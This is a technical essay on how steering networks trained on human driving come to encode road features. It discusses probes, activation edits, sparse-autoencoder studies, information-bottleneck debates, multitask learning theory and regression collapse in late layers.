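Suppose we probe a steering network for lane offset, the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, on held-out drives where the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.50 metres. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What the linear probe receives | $R^2$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A layer of the trained network | 0.80 | 0.22 m |
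| The same layer of an untrained network | 0.65 | 0.30 m |
| Raw pixels | 0.40 | 0.39 m |

The error column is $0.50\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Most of the improvement over pixels, from 0.40 to 0.65, comes from the network's architecture with random weights, so the 0.80 alone doesn't show that steering labels taught the network where the lane is. Training adds 0.15, which removes about 43% of the error variance that the untrained network left. That would be a real contribution if it recurred across several training runs and several sets of random weights. If the untrained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.79, a gap of 0.15 from a single pair would be weak evidence that training helped.

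For driving networks, we should also fit a probe to the steering output alone as a baseline. NVIDIA's extra training images were paired with corrective steering, so on a straight road the output of a network trained this way predicts lane offset fairly well. On curves, the same output can result from a bend in the road or from an off-centre car, so a layer that encodes the offset separately should predict it clearly better than the output does.

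If the layer passes all these checks, we know only that training made the offset easier to decode. The steering might depend on another feature encoded in the same layer, such as the angle of the left-hand marking.

### Changing the offset inside the network

The next experiment should therefore change the encoded offset without changing the image. The experimenter averages the layer's activations over frames in which the car is half a metre to the right, and subtracts the average over matched frames of similar scenes in which it is centred, to get a difference $d$. They then run a new, centred frame through the network, replace the layer's activations $h$ with $h + d$, and let the remaining layers compute the steering. Under NVIDIA's labelling rule, the correction for half a metre is about −0.001 at 15 metres per second. If the network uses the encoded offset as the labels require, its output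 should change by roughly that much. Adding a random vector of the same length as $d$ should change the output much less.

Moving the activations along the probe's own weights can change other features as well as the offset. Suppose one node's activation equals the offset plus the brightness of the scene, and another's equals the brightness alone. To read the offset, the probe subtracts the second from the first. Raising its reading by 0.5 along its weights adds 0.25 to the first node and takes 0.25 from the second, which corresponds to a darker scene as well as a displaced car. Moving the activations along the difference of averages, with brightness matched, changes only the first node.

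Adding $d$ can still mislead, because activations from real images may lie along a curve, and a straight-line edit can leave it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits that follow the curved surface, or manifold, formed by a network's activations. Suppose the far-left position produced the activations (1, 0), the far-right position produced (0, 1), and intermediate positions lay on a circular arc between them. The straight-line midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), would then be well inside the arc. No road position would produce it, so an odd steering response to it would be weak evidence about ordinary driving. Small edits, checked against activations from real frames, reduce this risk.

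A complementary test is to shift the road in the image by half a metre and reset only the offset's component of the activations to its value before the shift. If the steering then does not change, the shift affects steering through that component. If the steering still changes, the network gets the same information another way, or it encodes the offset in a way that the linear direction missed. NVIDIA's test could not distinguish these cases because it shifted salient pixels and observed only the output.

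Finally, the edit should stay on while the car drives in a simulator. If the edit adds a false half metre of rightward displacement at every frame, the car should drift left until its real displacement cancels the false one, then hold a line about half a metre left of its usual path. If the car leaves the road, that would suggest that the edit works only for views near the lane centre or that it disrupts something else. Comparing predictions on recorded frames would not reveal this failure, because those frames follow the human driver's path whatever the network predicts.

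### Interventions on driving models in 2026

Few experiments of this kind on driving policies have been published, and the most detailed ones from 2026 concern models with richer labels than steering. These experiments use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) believed they were the first to apply the method to end-to-end driving policies, but Motzkus and Bernhard had made a similar claim for their work three months earlier.

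Gagvani and colleagues studied a planner that takes one front camera image, the car's past motion and the intended route, and chooses among 50 possible paths for the next five seconds. The planner was built on a pretrained vision network with fixed weights and learned from recorded paths, with estimated depth as an auxiliary label. Clusters of dictionary entries matched the intended route (straight, left or right) in 98.3% of scenes, which is unsurprising because the route was an input. In a better test, they reran 9,000 images with each of six combinations of route and past motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the dictionary entries by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds did not depend on the image.

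They then asked an image-editing model to turn green lights red, add stop signs and add pedestrians. They also directly raised each of the dictionary entries that responded most and observed the planned braking. The two effects had the expected signs in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% from guessing, and their correlation was 0.17, so one explained about 3% of the variance in the other. Some edits were also faulty. One added a stop sign but warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

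Individual entries had clearer effects. Raising one of them moved the end of the planned path sideways by 0.43 standard deviations on average, and the direction was the same in 95% of the 64 scenes where that entry was most active. The path therefore responds to this entry, but the image edits involved lights, signs and pedestrians, so they don't show whether it encodes a lane edge or an intention to move over.

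Motzkus and Bernhard intervened on a model that rates candidate paths for safety, progress and compliance with traffic rules. They switched off three dictionary entries that appeared to have a harmful influence, and the model's overall score on a benchmark of recorded scenes rose from 0.496 to 0.593, though the fairer comparison is with 0.524, the score before they inserted the autoencoder. Compliance with the drivable area improved from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The entries clearly affect the model's choices, but it is less clear that they encoded a specific mistake, because any change that made the car more cautious might have had a similar effect. Switching off three random entries for comparison would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In another model they examined, removing the rear camera did not change the features, so the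 model had apparently learned to ignore that camera.

Neither study edited activations during closed-loop driving, in which the model's steering affects the images it receives next. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) edits the activations of a frozen controller while it controls groups of robots. A second network adjusts selected dictionary entries at every time step but sends no motor commands. Because this second network receives its own observations of the task, success would show that these entries can control the robots, but not that the original controller used them for the same purpose.

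*VLADriveBench* (2026) tested Alpamayo v1.5, a driving model that writes a short explanation before acting, by replacing that explanation at each step. In open-loop tests, text that called for braking lowered the model's output by about one standard deviation. The effects accumulated when the model drove in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. With a mention of a car inserted into the text, it had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise did, about a third of the route. An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, responded three to five times more weakly in the open-loop tests and drove too erratically in the simulator for a clean closed-loop comparison. A steering network trained on real camera footage could have the same problem, since it must drive competently in the simulator before researchers can interpret how an edit affects its driving.

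## Why would one number per image make a network learn road features?

Probes and edited activations can show that a steering network encodes the lane's position, but not why training on steering produced that encoding. The label does not indicate where in the image to look. The encoding arises partly from how the training algorithm spreads the steering error over the network, and partly from the variety of images for which one set of weights has to keep that error small. A network can still predict the steering perfectly without representing everything that a person would call the geometry of the road.

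### How a steering error reaches the first layer

For a single frame, let $\hat y$ be the steering that the network proposes and $a$ the demonstrator's. Backpropagation, the standard training method, computes for every weight $w$ in the network

$$\frac{\partial(\hat y-a)^2}{\partial w}=2(\hat y-a)\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial w}$$

and moves $w$ a small step in the opposite direction. The first factor is twice the steering error, and it is the same for all 250,000 or so weights in NVIDIA's network. The second factor is the amount by which the output would change if that weight rose slightly, and it differs from weight to weight and from image to image. The label therefore contributes one number, which the image and the current weights turn into 250,000 separate adjustments.

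A chain of two weights shows how the steering error trains an early filter. A filter with weight $w = 0.5$ receives a pixel value of 1, and its activation is multiplied by a later weight $v = 0.02$ to give a steering output of 0.01. If the demonstrator steered 0.03, the error is −0.02 and the derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$ is 2 × (−0.02) × 0.02 = −0.0008, so training strengthens the filter. With $v = -0.02$, the output would be −0.01 and the derivative +0.0016, so training would weaken the filter. With $v = 0$, the derivative is zero. Training therefore changes an early filter whenever doing so would lower the steering error, and a filter with no influence on the steering keeps its random starting weights.

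Before any selection, NVIDIA's 2.6 million frames also supplied roughly ten steering values per weight. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If we count only one independent value for every two seconds of the 72 hours of driving, about 130,000 remain, half the number of weights, though the shifted and rotated images added more. A network with more weights than independent labels could in principle memorise them, so the number of labels doesn't by itself explain why the network would learn anything about roads.

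### Why varied roads favour edges over pixels

The variety of the images explains more. Let $u$ be 1 when a patch near the left side of the picture shows the verge, and 0 when it shows the road. When $u = 1$, the car is too far left and the demonstrator steers right by 0.01. Let $x$ be the patch's brightness minus the road's. Then $x = u$ on roads with a pale verge, and $x = -u$ on roads with a dark one.

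If both kinds of road are equally common, the average of $x$ times the steering is zero. A network that could only multiply the brightness by a fixed weight would do best with a weight of zero, because any other weight that reduces the error on one kind of road increases it at least as much on the other. Two nodes can solve the problem if one computes $\max(0, x)$ and the other $\max(0, -x)$, because their sum is $|x|$, which equals $u$ on every road. So the error falls once the network has a simple edge detector, made of two filters that together respond to a change of brightness in either direction.

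The loss favours whatever features lower the average error over the recorded frames, whether or not they are general. If every training road had a pale verge, a node that detects pale verges would be enough, and adding a node for another feature would not lower the error. Across roads and weather as varied as those in NVIDIA's recordings, the boundary of the drivable surface predicts steering, but no fixed pattern of pixel values does. A guard rail or a row of parked cars may predict it nearly as well, and where one always appears alongside the boundary, the loss does not favour learning the boundary over the other.

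### What convolution and depth contribute

Convolution makes this learning much easier because it applies the same weights across the image. A first-layer kernel in NVIDIA's network has 75 weights, 5 × 5 for each of three colour planes, and the network applies them at 31 × 98 = 3,038 positions. Each frame's adjustment to these weights sums the contributions from all those positions, so a kerb on the left in one frame and a kerb on the right in another train the same 75 weights. A fully connected first layer with the same numbers of inputs and outputs would need about 2.9 billion weights and would have to learn to detect a kerb separately at every position. Bojarski and colleagues count 27 million connections and 250,000 parameters, so the network uses each parameter in about 108 places on average.

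Depth lets later layers share what the early ones compute. Each of the 36 second-layer kernels takes all 24 first-layer feature maps as input, so the adjustment to a first-layer kernel sums contributions from all 36. A kernel that detects slanted boundaries can help locate a painted line, a kerb and a grass verge, so it gets consistent adjustments from frames that contain any of them, whereas a kernel that suits one billboard gets useful adjustments only from the few frames that show it.

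But the architecture also makes good steering weaker evidence that the network has learned road features. Filters with random weights already respond to edges, so training can lower the error by changing only how later layers combine those responses. We can tell from the derivative of the error that early filters can become specialised for roads, but not how far they do.

### What the best prediction requires

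Under squared error one can state exactly what training aims at. Let $m(o) = E[a \mid o]$ be the average action that the demonstrator takes when the observation is $o$. For any policy $f$,

$$E\bigl[(a-f(o))^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(a-m(o))^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(m(o)-f(o))^2\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the spread of the demonstrator's actions around their average, which no policy can reduce. The second is zero only when $f(o) = m(o)$ for almost every observation. The best predictor is therefore the average action given the image, even when that average is a bad action, as with the tree in the middle of a path.

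A layer's representation $z = \phi(o)$ must contain enough information to compute this average, so $g(\phi(o)) = m(o)$ for some function $g$. Squared error requires only this, which is a weaker condition than sufficiency. Statisticians call a representation sufficient for the action if the probabilities of the possible actions given $z$ are the same as those given the whole observation. A sufficient representation is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation, so that it contains nothing superfluous.

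The camera image and the single number $m(o)$ are both sufficient, and $m(o)$ is the minimal representation under the weaker condition. Many other sufficient representations lie between these two, such as a list of road edges, or the same list with the colour of the sky added. All of them allow the same lowest error, so we cannot infer from a low error which one the network has.

Bojarski and colleagues argued that end-to-end training permits smaller networks because the system learns to solve the problem "with the minimal number of processing steps". But their loss was the mean squared steering error, which doesn't penalise extra processing steps or information that the steering doesn't need.

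### Different roads with the same steering value

An invented steering law shows how little the label can require. Suppose the demonstrator always steers according to

$$\frac{1}{r}=c-0.01e-0.1h$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the road, $e$ is the car's offset to the right of the lane centre in metres, and $h$ is its heading error in radians, positive when the car points too far right. (The coefficient 0.01 is roughly what a rule of returning to the lane centre within two seconds gives at 7 metres per second.)

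With $h = 0$, a gentle right-hand bend, a straight road with the car too far left, and a sharper bend with the car too far right can all have the label 0.005:

| Scene | $c$ | $e$ | Lane centre level with the car | Lane centre 20 m ahead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle right bend, car centred | 0.005 | 0 | 0 m | 1 m to the right | 0.005 |
| Straight road, car left of centre | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 m to the right | 0.5 m to the right | 0.005 |
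| Sharper right bend, car right of centre | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.5 m to the left | 1.5 m to the right | 0.005 |

The network can give the same output for scenes that require the same steering angle, even if they differ in curvature, offset and heading. Earlier layers may still compute these three quantities separately before adding them, in which case a probe would find all three.

However, the same sum can also be computed from other quantities. Seen from the car, the lane centre at a distance of $d$ metres lies about $y(d) = -e - hd + cd^2/2$ metres to the right. Adding the positions at 0 and 20 metres and multiplying by 0.005 gives exactly $c - 0.01e - 0.1h$. A network could therefore follow the law perfectly by locating the lane centre at two distances, without computing the curvature. Other pairs of distances also work, such as 5 and 30 metres with weights of 0.008 and 0.002.

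The difference would matter when probing the network. If the car is centred on a straight road but points 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the left, the lane centre is directly beneath the car and one metre to its right 20 metres ahead. These are the same positions as in the gentle bend, so the law again gives 0.005. If a layer encodes only those two positions, no probe of that layer can distinguish the bend from the misaligned car, although the network steers correctly in both cases. A failed probe for curvature therefore would not show that the network had failed to learn about the road.

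All these solutions depend on where the lane lies, which is all the argument from the label can establish. If no other cue predicts the demonstrator's steering, a network that predicts it accurately has to extract the lane's position in some form. The label doesn't determine whether that form is curvature and offset, a pair of points, or something people have no name for.

### Do networks discard what the label does not need?

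The information-bottleneck theory would, if correct, narrow the possibilities. It treats a good representation as a compromise between keeping information about the label and discarding information about the input. With $I$ for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, the ideal representation minimises

$$I(O;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;A)$$

where $O$ is the observation, $Z$ the representation, $A$ the action, and $\beta$ sets the price of losing information about the action. When $\beta$ is very large, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient representation.

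Proponents of the information bottleneck held that ordinary training produces such representations without anyone adding its formula to the loss. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts, they expected deeper layers to be increasingly compressed sufficient statistics, and they reported that training has a quick fitting phase followed by a long compression phase. In driving, this would mean that the network gradually discards the colour of the sky because steering doesn't depend on it.

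It is uncontroversial that a layer whose only input is the previous layer cannot contain more information about the image than that layer does. Researchers disagree about whether training makes the layers discard more and more of this information. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that critics saw a compression phase only with activation functions that level off at their extremes. This suggests that the compression is an artefact of measurement. Researchers commonly estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins, and activations that crowd together near an extreme value fall into the same bin even though they still differ. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) reports the same objection, that the two phases result from this binning.

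The evidence for compression is weaker still in convolutional networks, the kind used for steering. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in the convolutional or fully connected layers of standard networks, even with an activation function that levels off. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen in which only the output layer showed compression consistently. We therefore can't assume that a steering network removes information it doesn't need for steering. Irrelevant information may survive because keeping it doesn't increase the training error. The layers near the output may be an exception because they are small; the last of them has only ten nodes in NVIDIA's network.

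### How many labels would recover the underlying features?

If one steering value leaves the representation so open, more labels should narrow it down. A branch of learning theory asks how many different tasks it takes to recover features that the tasks share. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, study $T$ tasks with labels of the form

$$y=\langle w_t,\phi(x)\rangle+\text{noise}$$

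where all tasks share the features $\phi(x)$ and each task $t$ has its own weights $w_t$. In this notation the steering law is one task, with weights (1, −0.01, −0.1) on the features $(c, e, h)$. Its labels reveal that one combination of the three.

A second driver with a different style would reveal more. Suppose the second driver corrects offsets half as strongly and steers $c - 0.005e - 0.1h$. Subtracting the first driver's steering leaves $0.005e$. The offset is 200 times this difference, so a network that can imitate both drivers contains the offset. A third driver who reacts differently to heading errors would separate $c$ from $h$. The drivers need to differ substantially, though, because the factor of 200 also multiplies the network's errors. If the network predicts each driver's steering with an independent error of 0.0005, the offset it implies is off by about 14 centimetres.

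This works only if the network receives the driver's identity. If the recordings are pooled without driver labels and both drivers are equally common, the best prediction is the average of the two drivers' actions, $c - 0.0075e - 0.1h$, which is again a single combination. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) shows this formally for linear tasks. The average product of input and label, computed separately for each task, identifies the space that the shared features span. If the task weights average to zero, the same quantity computed over the pooled data is zero, so it can't identify that space.

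Du and colleagues require the weight vectors of the tasks to cover all $k$ feature directions with comparable strength. When they do, the expected error on a new task shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2}$$

for linear features of $d$ inputs, with $n_1$ examples from each old task and $n_2$ from the new one. Learning the new task alone gives an error of about $d/n_2$. With 1,000 inputs and three features, and plenty of data from the old tasks, the number of new examples needed is proportional to three instead of 1,000.

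Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to other losses and to deep networks with a linear last step. They point out that if no training task depends on some component of the true features, the learner cannot distinguish that component from a spurious one. Tasks that are all alike reveal only a "narrow slice of the representation". The paper's error bound contains a factor $1/\tilde\nu$, where $\tilde\nu$ measures how well the tasks cover the least covered direction. For one steering task and three features, $\tilde\nu$ is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Success at steering therefore does not guarantee that the network has the other features, though it may compute them on the way to its output or retain them from the image.

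Adding many similar labels doesn't help in learning a feature that they don't depend on. In *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) consider $T$ linear tasks. All but one depend on the same feature, and the last depends on a different one. As long as $T$ is not much larger than the number $n$ of examples per task, the best achievable error in estimating the two-feature space is of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, regardless of $T$. This is about as good as learning the rare feature from its one task alone. By analogy, a network trained on ninety-nine labels that depend on lane position and one that depends on heading would learn about heading no faster than it would from the heading label alone.

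Most of these results assume that the step from features to label is linear. In NVIDIA's network, only the step from the last ten nodes to the steering value is linear, and three fully connected layers separate the convolutional features from the output. With a linear step, learning $d$ features requires at least $d$ tasks. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) shows that if the step is even a shallow nonlinear network, the number needed can grow as $2^d$, or roughly a thousand tasks for ten features. A flexible final stage can compensate for poor features on the tasks it has seen, so success on those tasks is weaker evidence that the features are good.

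Xu and Tewari also show that one task with several outputs can be as good as several tasks. That result helps only if the outputs depend on different features. ALVINN's 45 steering outputs would help little, because together they encoded a single curvature.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, apply the theory to behavioural cloning. Their method learns one representation from $T$ experts who pursue different goals, with a separate linear policy for each expert, and then uses the frozen representation to imitate a new expert. Over $H$ steps of acting, the new policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $H^2(2\gamma+\epsilon)$, where $\gamma$ measures how well any shared representation can fit all the experts, and

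$$\epsilon = c_1\frac{G}{T\sqrt n}+c_2\frac{R\sqrt K}{\sqrt n}+c_3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{T}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples per expert, $G$ the complexity of the possible representations, $R$ a limit on the size of their outputs, $K$ the number of actions, and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The last term shrinks only as the number of experts grows, however much data each one provides, so the bound guarantees little about a representation learned from a single expert.

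Learning from a single demonstrator looks more promising in the same paper's experiments. In a simulated combination lock task with irrelevant noisy features added to the observations, a representation learned from even one expert improved the imitation of a new one. One plausible reason is that a single expert's actions are enough to teach a network which inputs to ignore. In the other task, each expert controlled a simulated swimmer with a different target velocity. With only two or four experts, learning from scratch did better than using the frozen representation once there were enough samples. Arora and colleagues attribute this to a suboptimal representation, which more data for the new task could not fix.

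Even ideal coverage by many tasks does not fully determine a network's features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) restates a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues for models with many tasks. Under the theorem's assumptions, two models that make the same predictions have features that differ only by an invertible linear map. A linear probe could then recover curvature and offset from either model, but no single node need correspond to either one. Separating the features fully takes more. In the ideal case, according to *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), each feature matters to its own distinctive subset of the tasks. Steering depends on curvature, offset and heading at once, so it cannot separate them in this way.

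Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a stronger result for yes-or-no tasks. Their model receives a series of noisy observations of a point with $D$ hidden coordinates and must judge which side of several boundaries the point is on. If there are at least $D$ tasks and their boundaries face in enough different directions, a model that gives the correct probabilities must encode the best estimate of all $D$ coordinates. The point's distance from each boundary can be worked out from the corresponding probability, and enough distances fix its position. The noise is essential, because without it the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, whatever the distance.

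Experiments tested this with recurrent networks, which update their activations as each observation arrives, and with transformers, the architecture behind language models. With two coordinates and enough tasks, a linear probe fitted to three quadrants of the hidden space achieved a median $R^2$ of 0.96 on the fourth across five recurrent networks. Recovery was poor whenever there were fewer tasks than coordinates. A steering value is more informative than a yes-or-no answer because it gives a distance directly, but it is still one measurement of a scene with at least three relevant coordinates.

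Recovering every coordinate may be more than a policy needs. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) proposes identifying only the hidden factors that matter to the task, which requires weaker assumptions. For a robot arm, these include the object's pose and the gripper's position, but not the lighting or textures. For the steering law above, locating the lane at two distances would be enough. A network that did this would have learned what the task requires, even if a probe for curvature found nothing.

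## How much information survives in the layers near the output?

Ordinary training doesn't seem to make a whole network discard information that the steering label doesn't need, but the layers nearest the output may do so. Under common training settings, their activations come close to having only as many dimensions as the label, which is one for a steering network. This effect is called neural regression collapse. A network could therefore encode curvature, offset and heading separately in its middle layers, but little more than the steering value in its last layers.

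The idea comes from image classification. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho found that if training continues after a classifier has fitted its training images, the last-layer activations for all images of a class converge to a single point. Images of cats, for example, end up with nearly the same activations whatever the cat's pose or colour. Steering angle is a continuous label with no classes, so the equivalent for continuous labels needs its own definition.

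### Four conditions for collapse

Take a label with $t$ dimensions. Record a layer's activations for every training image, subtract their average, and find the $t$ perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Let the columns of $U$ be these directions and $\Sigma_H$ the covariance matrix of the activations, whose trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_H)$ is their total variance. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, give four conditions for a collapsed layer:

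| Condition | In words | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | Nearly all the variance lies in $t$ directions | $1-\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top\Sigma_H U)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_H)$ is close to 0 |
| Alignment with the target | Within those directions, the activations vary as the labels do | $\mathrm{CKA}(H,Y)$ is close to 1 |
| Alignment of features and weights | The weights applied to the activations respond mainly to the same directions | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_k\cos\theta_k$ is close to 1 |
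| Linear predictability | A linear function of the activations predicts the label about as well as the whole network does | $\frac{1}{N}\lVert H(H^{\dagger}Y)-Y\rVert^2\approx\frac{1}{N}\lVert f(X)-Y\rVert^2$ |

Here $H$ holds the activations for all $N$ images, $Y$ holds the labels, $f(X)$ holds the network's predictions, and $H^{\dagger}Y$ is the best linear fit. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between images' activations match the similarities between their labels. For a single steering value, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the label and the position along the main direction. The $\theta_k$ are the angles between the directions in which the activations vary most and the directions to which the weights respond most.

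The noise share is the fraction of a layer's variance that lies outside its main directions, with one main direction for each quantity in the label. Suppose a layer's activations vary along three directions, with variances of 9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the label is steering alone, the noise share is 1 − 9/10 = 0.10. If the label is steering and speed, it is 1 − 9.9/10 = 0.01, so the same activations count as more collapsed. Variance outside the main directions counts as noise even if it encodes something useful, such as the car's offset.

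In a perfectly collapsed steering layer, all images would lie on a straight line, ordered by steering value. Under the invented steering law of the previous section, a gentle bend and a straight road with the car half a metre too far left both require a value of 0.005. Images of the two situations would therefore fall on the same point, so no probe could tell them apart.

Real layers only approach this state, and the noise share measures variance, not information. In the example, the weakest direction has 1% of the variance. If it encoded the offset exactly, a linear probe could still recover the offset perfectly by giving that direction a large weight. Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target", but a low noise share can't establish that a layer meets this definition. Checking that would require fitting probes for other properties.

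### Why a small penalty on the weights causes collapse

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, introduced the idea of collapse for regression and found that last-layer activations collapsed on all six data sets they tested. Three contained demonstrations by programs that controlled simulated robots. Two contained 600,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator, labelled with speed alone in one and with speed and steering angle in the other. The sixth contained photographs of faces, labelled with ages.

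But the collapse occurred only with weight decay, a common method of reducing overfitting that adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. A small amount of weight decay was enough to cause it.

The explanation uses a simplified model, the unconstrained feature model, which treats each image's last-layer activations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any activations at all. For a single label $a_i$ on each of $M$ images, the model minimises

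$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w\cdot h_i+b-a_i)^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert h_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

over the activations $h_i$, the final weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and the label is 2 above the average. The activations (2, 0) and (2, 5) give the same correct prediction, but their squared lengths are 4 and 29, so the penalty favours (2, 0). Any component perpendicular to $w$ adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. At the minimum, all the activations therefore lie on one line, at distances from the centre proportional to $|a_i-\bar a|$, where $\bar a$ is the average label. Without penalties, (2, 5) and (2, −40) are as good as (2, 0), and nothing favours collapse.

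Penalties also pull the predictions towards the average. If the labels have standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's best prediction satisfies

$$\hat a_i-\bar a=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_H\lambda_W}}{\sigma}\right)(a_i-\bar a)$$

as long as the bracket is positive. With a standard deviation of 0.005 in NVIDIA's steering units and both penalties at 0.001, the predictions would have 80% of the correct deviation from the average. With both penalties at 0.005, the model would always predict the average, and even the information about steering would be gone.

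The model shows why a penalty favours collapse, but it leaves out the images and the earlier layers. We therefore can't use it to infer what a real network encodes in its middle layers, or how closely training approaches the minimum. It also gives no reason to expect collapse in a network trained without such a penalty. If NVIDIA minimised only the squared steering error, the ten nodes before PilotNet's output could have encoded offset and curvature separately.

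### Collapse below the last layer of a driving network

Rangamani and Unal found that collapse also occurred before the last layer. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to predict speed and steering on 50,000 images from the CARLA simulator. Every layer from the first collapsed one to the output met all four conditions, while layers farther from the output were less likely to meet them. They found the same pattern in a 34-layer network that estimated ages from faces and in eight-layer networks that cloned the behaviour of simulated robots.

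The driving network collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005. With 0.0005, 0.00005 or none, its training and test losses were low, but its noise share stayed high and its features and weights were poorly aligned. A network can therefore predict speed and steering well without collapsing. Probing a late layer could give very different results for two networks with similar errors because they were trained with different weight decay. The weight decay needed for collapse probably also depends on the data and the length of training.

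The late layers can keep fewer dimensions than the label has values. One of Rangamani and Unal's data sets had four label values per example, all measurements of how long the same computation took. These values were so strongly correlated that they amounted to one dimension, and the late layers collapsed to one dimension too. By the same logic, adding the angle of the front wheels to a steering-wheel label should not add a dimension to the last layers of a driving network.

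Late activations concentrate in about as many directions as the label has dimensions. The measurements don't show what the extra variance in the middle layers encodes, and neither study probed its driving network for lane position or other vehicles. The only single-valued driving label was speed, so neither study trained a driving network on steering alone.

### When collapse goes with worse predictions

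Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found that strongly collapsed regression networks had higher test errors than others, even though a collapsed layer has removed whatever the label doesn't need.

They explained this with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, flat or curved, that a set of points forms. In ALVINN's steering targets, for example, the hill-shaped pattern traced a curve that bent through many dimensions as it slid across the 45 outputs, but one number was enough to locate it on the curve.

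The intrinsic dimension $d$ of the activations was estimated by dividing the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the share of points with a ratio above $x$ is $x^{-d}$. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points in one dimension and a quarter of them in two.

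In strongly collapsed networks, the last layer typically had a lower intrinsic dimension than the labels. For a simulated running robot with six motor commands, the labels had an intrinsic dimension of 5.3, while the last-layer activations of one collapsed network had 3.6. A smooth function of so few coordinates cannot produce every combination of commands in the labels, so some error is unavoidable.

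Among networks without this shortage, the best dimension for the activations depended on the data. When data were scarce or noisy, test error was lowest when the activations and labels had about the same intrinsic dimension. With plentiful, clean data, the error kept falling as the dimension of the activations rose.

Andriopoulos and colleagues also studied policies cloned from images of a running robot, using 20,000 or 80,000 demonstrations, and ran them in closed loop in the simulator. Performance peaked when the last layer's intrinsic dimension was close to six, the dimension of the labels. Policies with similar prediction errors could perform quite differently, so the intrinsic dimension provided information beyond the prediction error.

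These results are correlations. Stronger weight decay lowers the intrinsic dimension, but it also makes the data harder to fit in other ways. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training, so weight decay alone is a less likely explanation. On the robot-state data sets, however, they used only one random seed.

How this applies to steering is unclear, because every label in the study had at least two dimensions. A steering value has one, and activations can't have a lower intrinsic dimension than that unless they cluster at separate points or become constant. A steering network can therefore undergo little of the harmful kind of compression. Human steering is also noisy, so if the pattern holds for steering, a last layer with roughly one dimension might give the best predictions when data are scarce.

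### What cloned robot policies keep before the final layers

Evidence about which features survive farther from the output comes from robots that manipulate objects. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (Qi, Yin and Yang, 2024) studies policies in which a vision encoder turns images into a list of activations and a decoder turns those activations into a sequence of actions. It examines the activations passed from the encoder to the decoder.

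In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into a target position. A person demonstrated this 500 times in simulation, which gave 55,480 training samples. For each image, Qi and colleagues computed how far the target lay from the block in the horizontal and vertical directions and how far the block had to turn. The signs of these three numbers define eight classes, such as "left, down and anticlockwise". They then measured how tightly the encoder's activations clustered, using for each pair of classes

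$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation in class $c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance around it. The value is small when the classes form tight groups that are far apart.

The activations clustered by these eight position classes, although the training labels contained only actions. Qi and colleagues found no such clustering when they grouped the images by similar action sequences instead. Clustering was only slightly weaker when they divided the positions into 64 or 216 classes, so the activations also distinguished between positions within each of the eight classes. We would expect these results if the encoder represents where the block is relative to its target and the decoder computes the movements.

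The result fits the idea that action labels can leave rich features in middle layers, but each label covered a sequence of future movements rather than a single steering value. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task with only four possible actions, the encoder's activations clustered by action.

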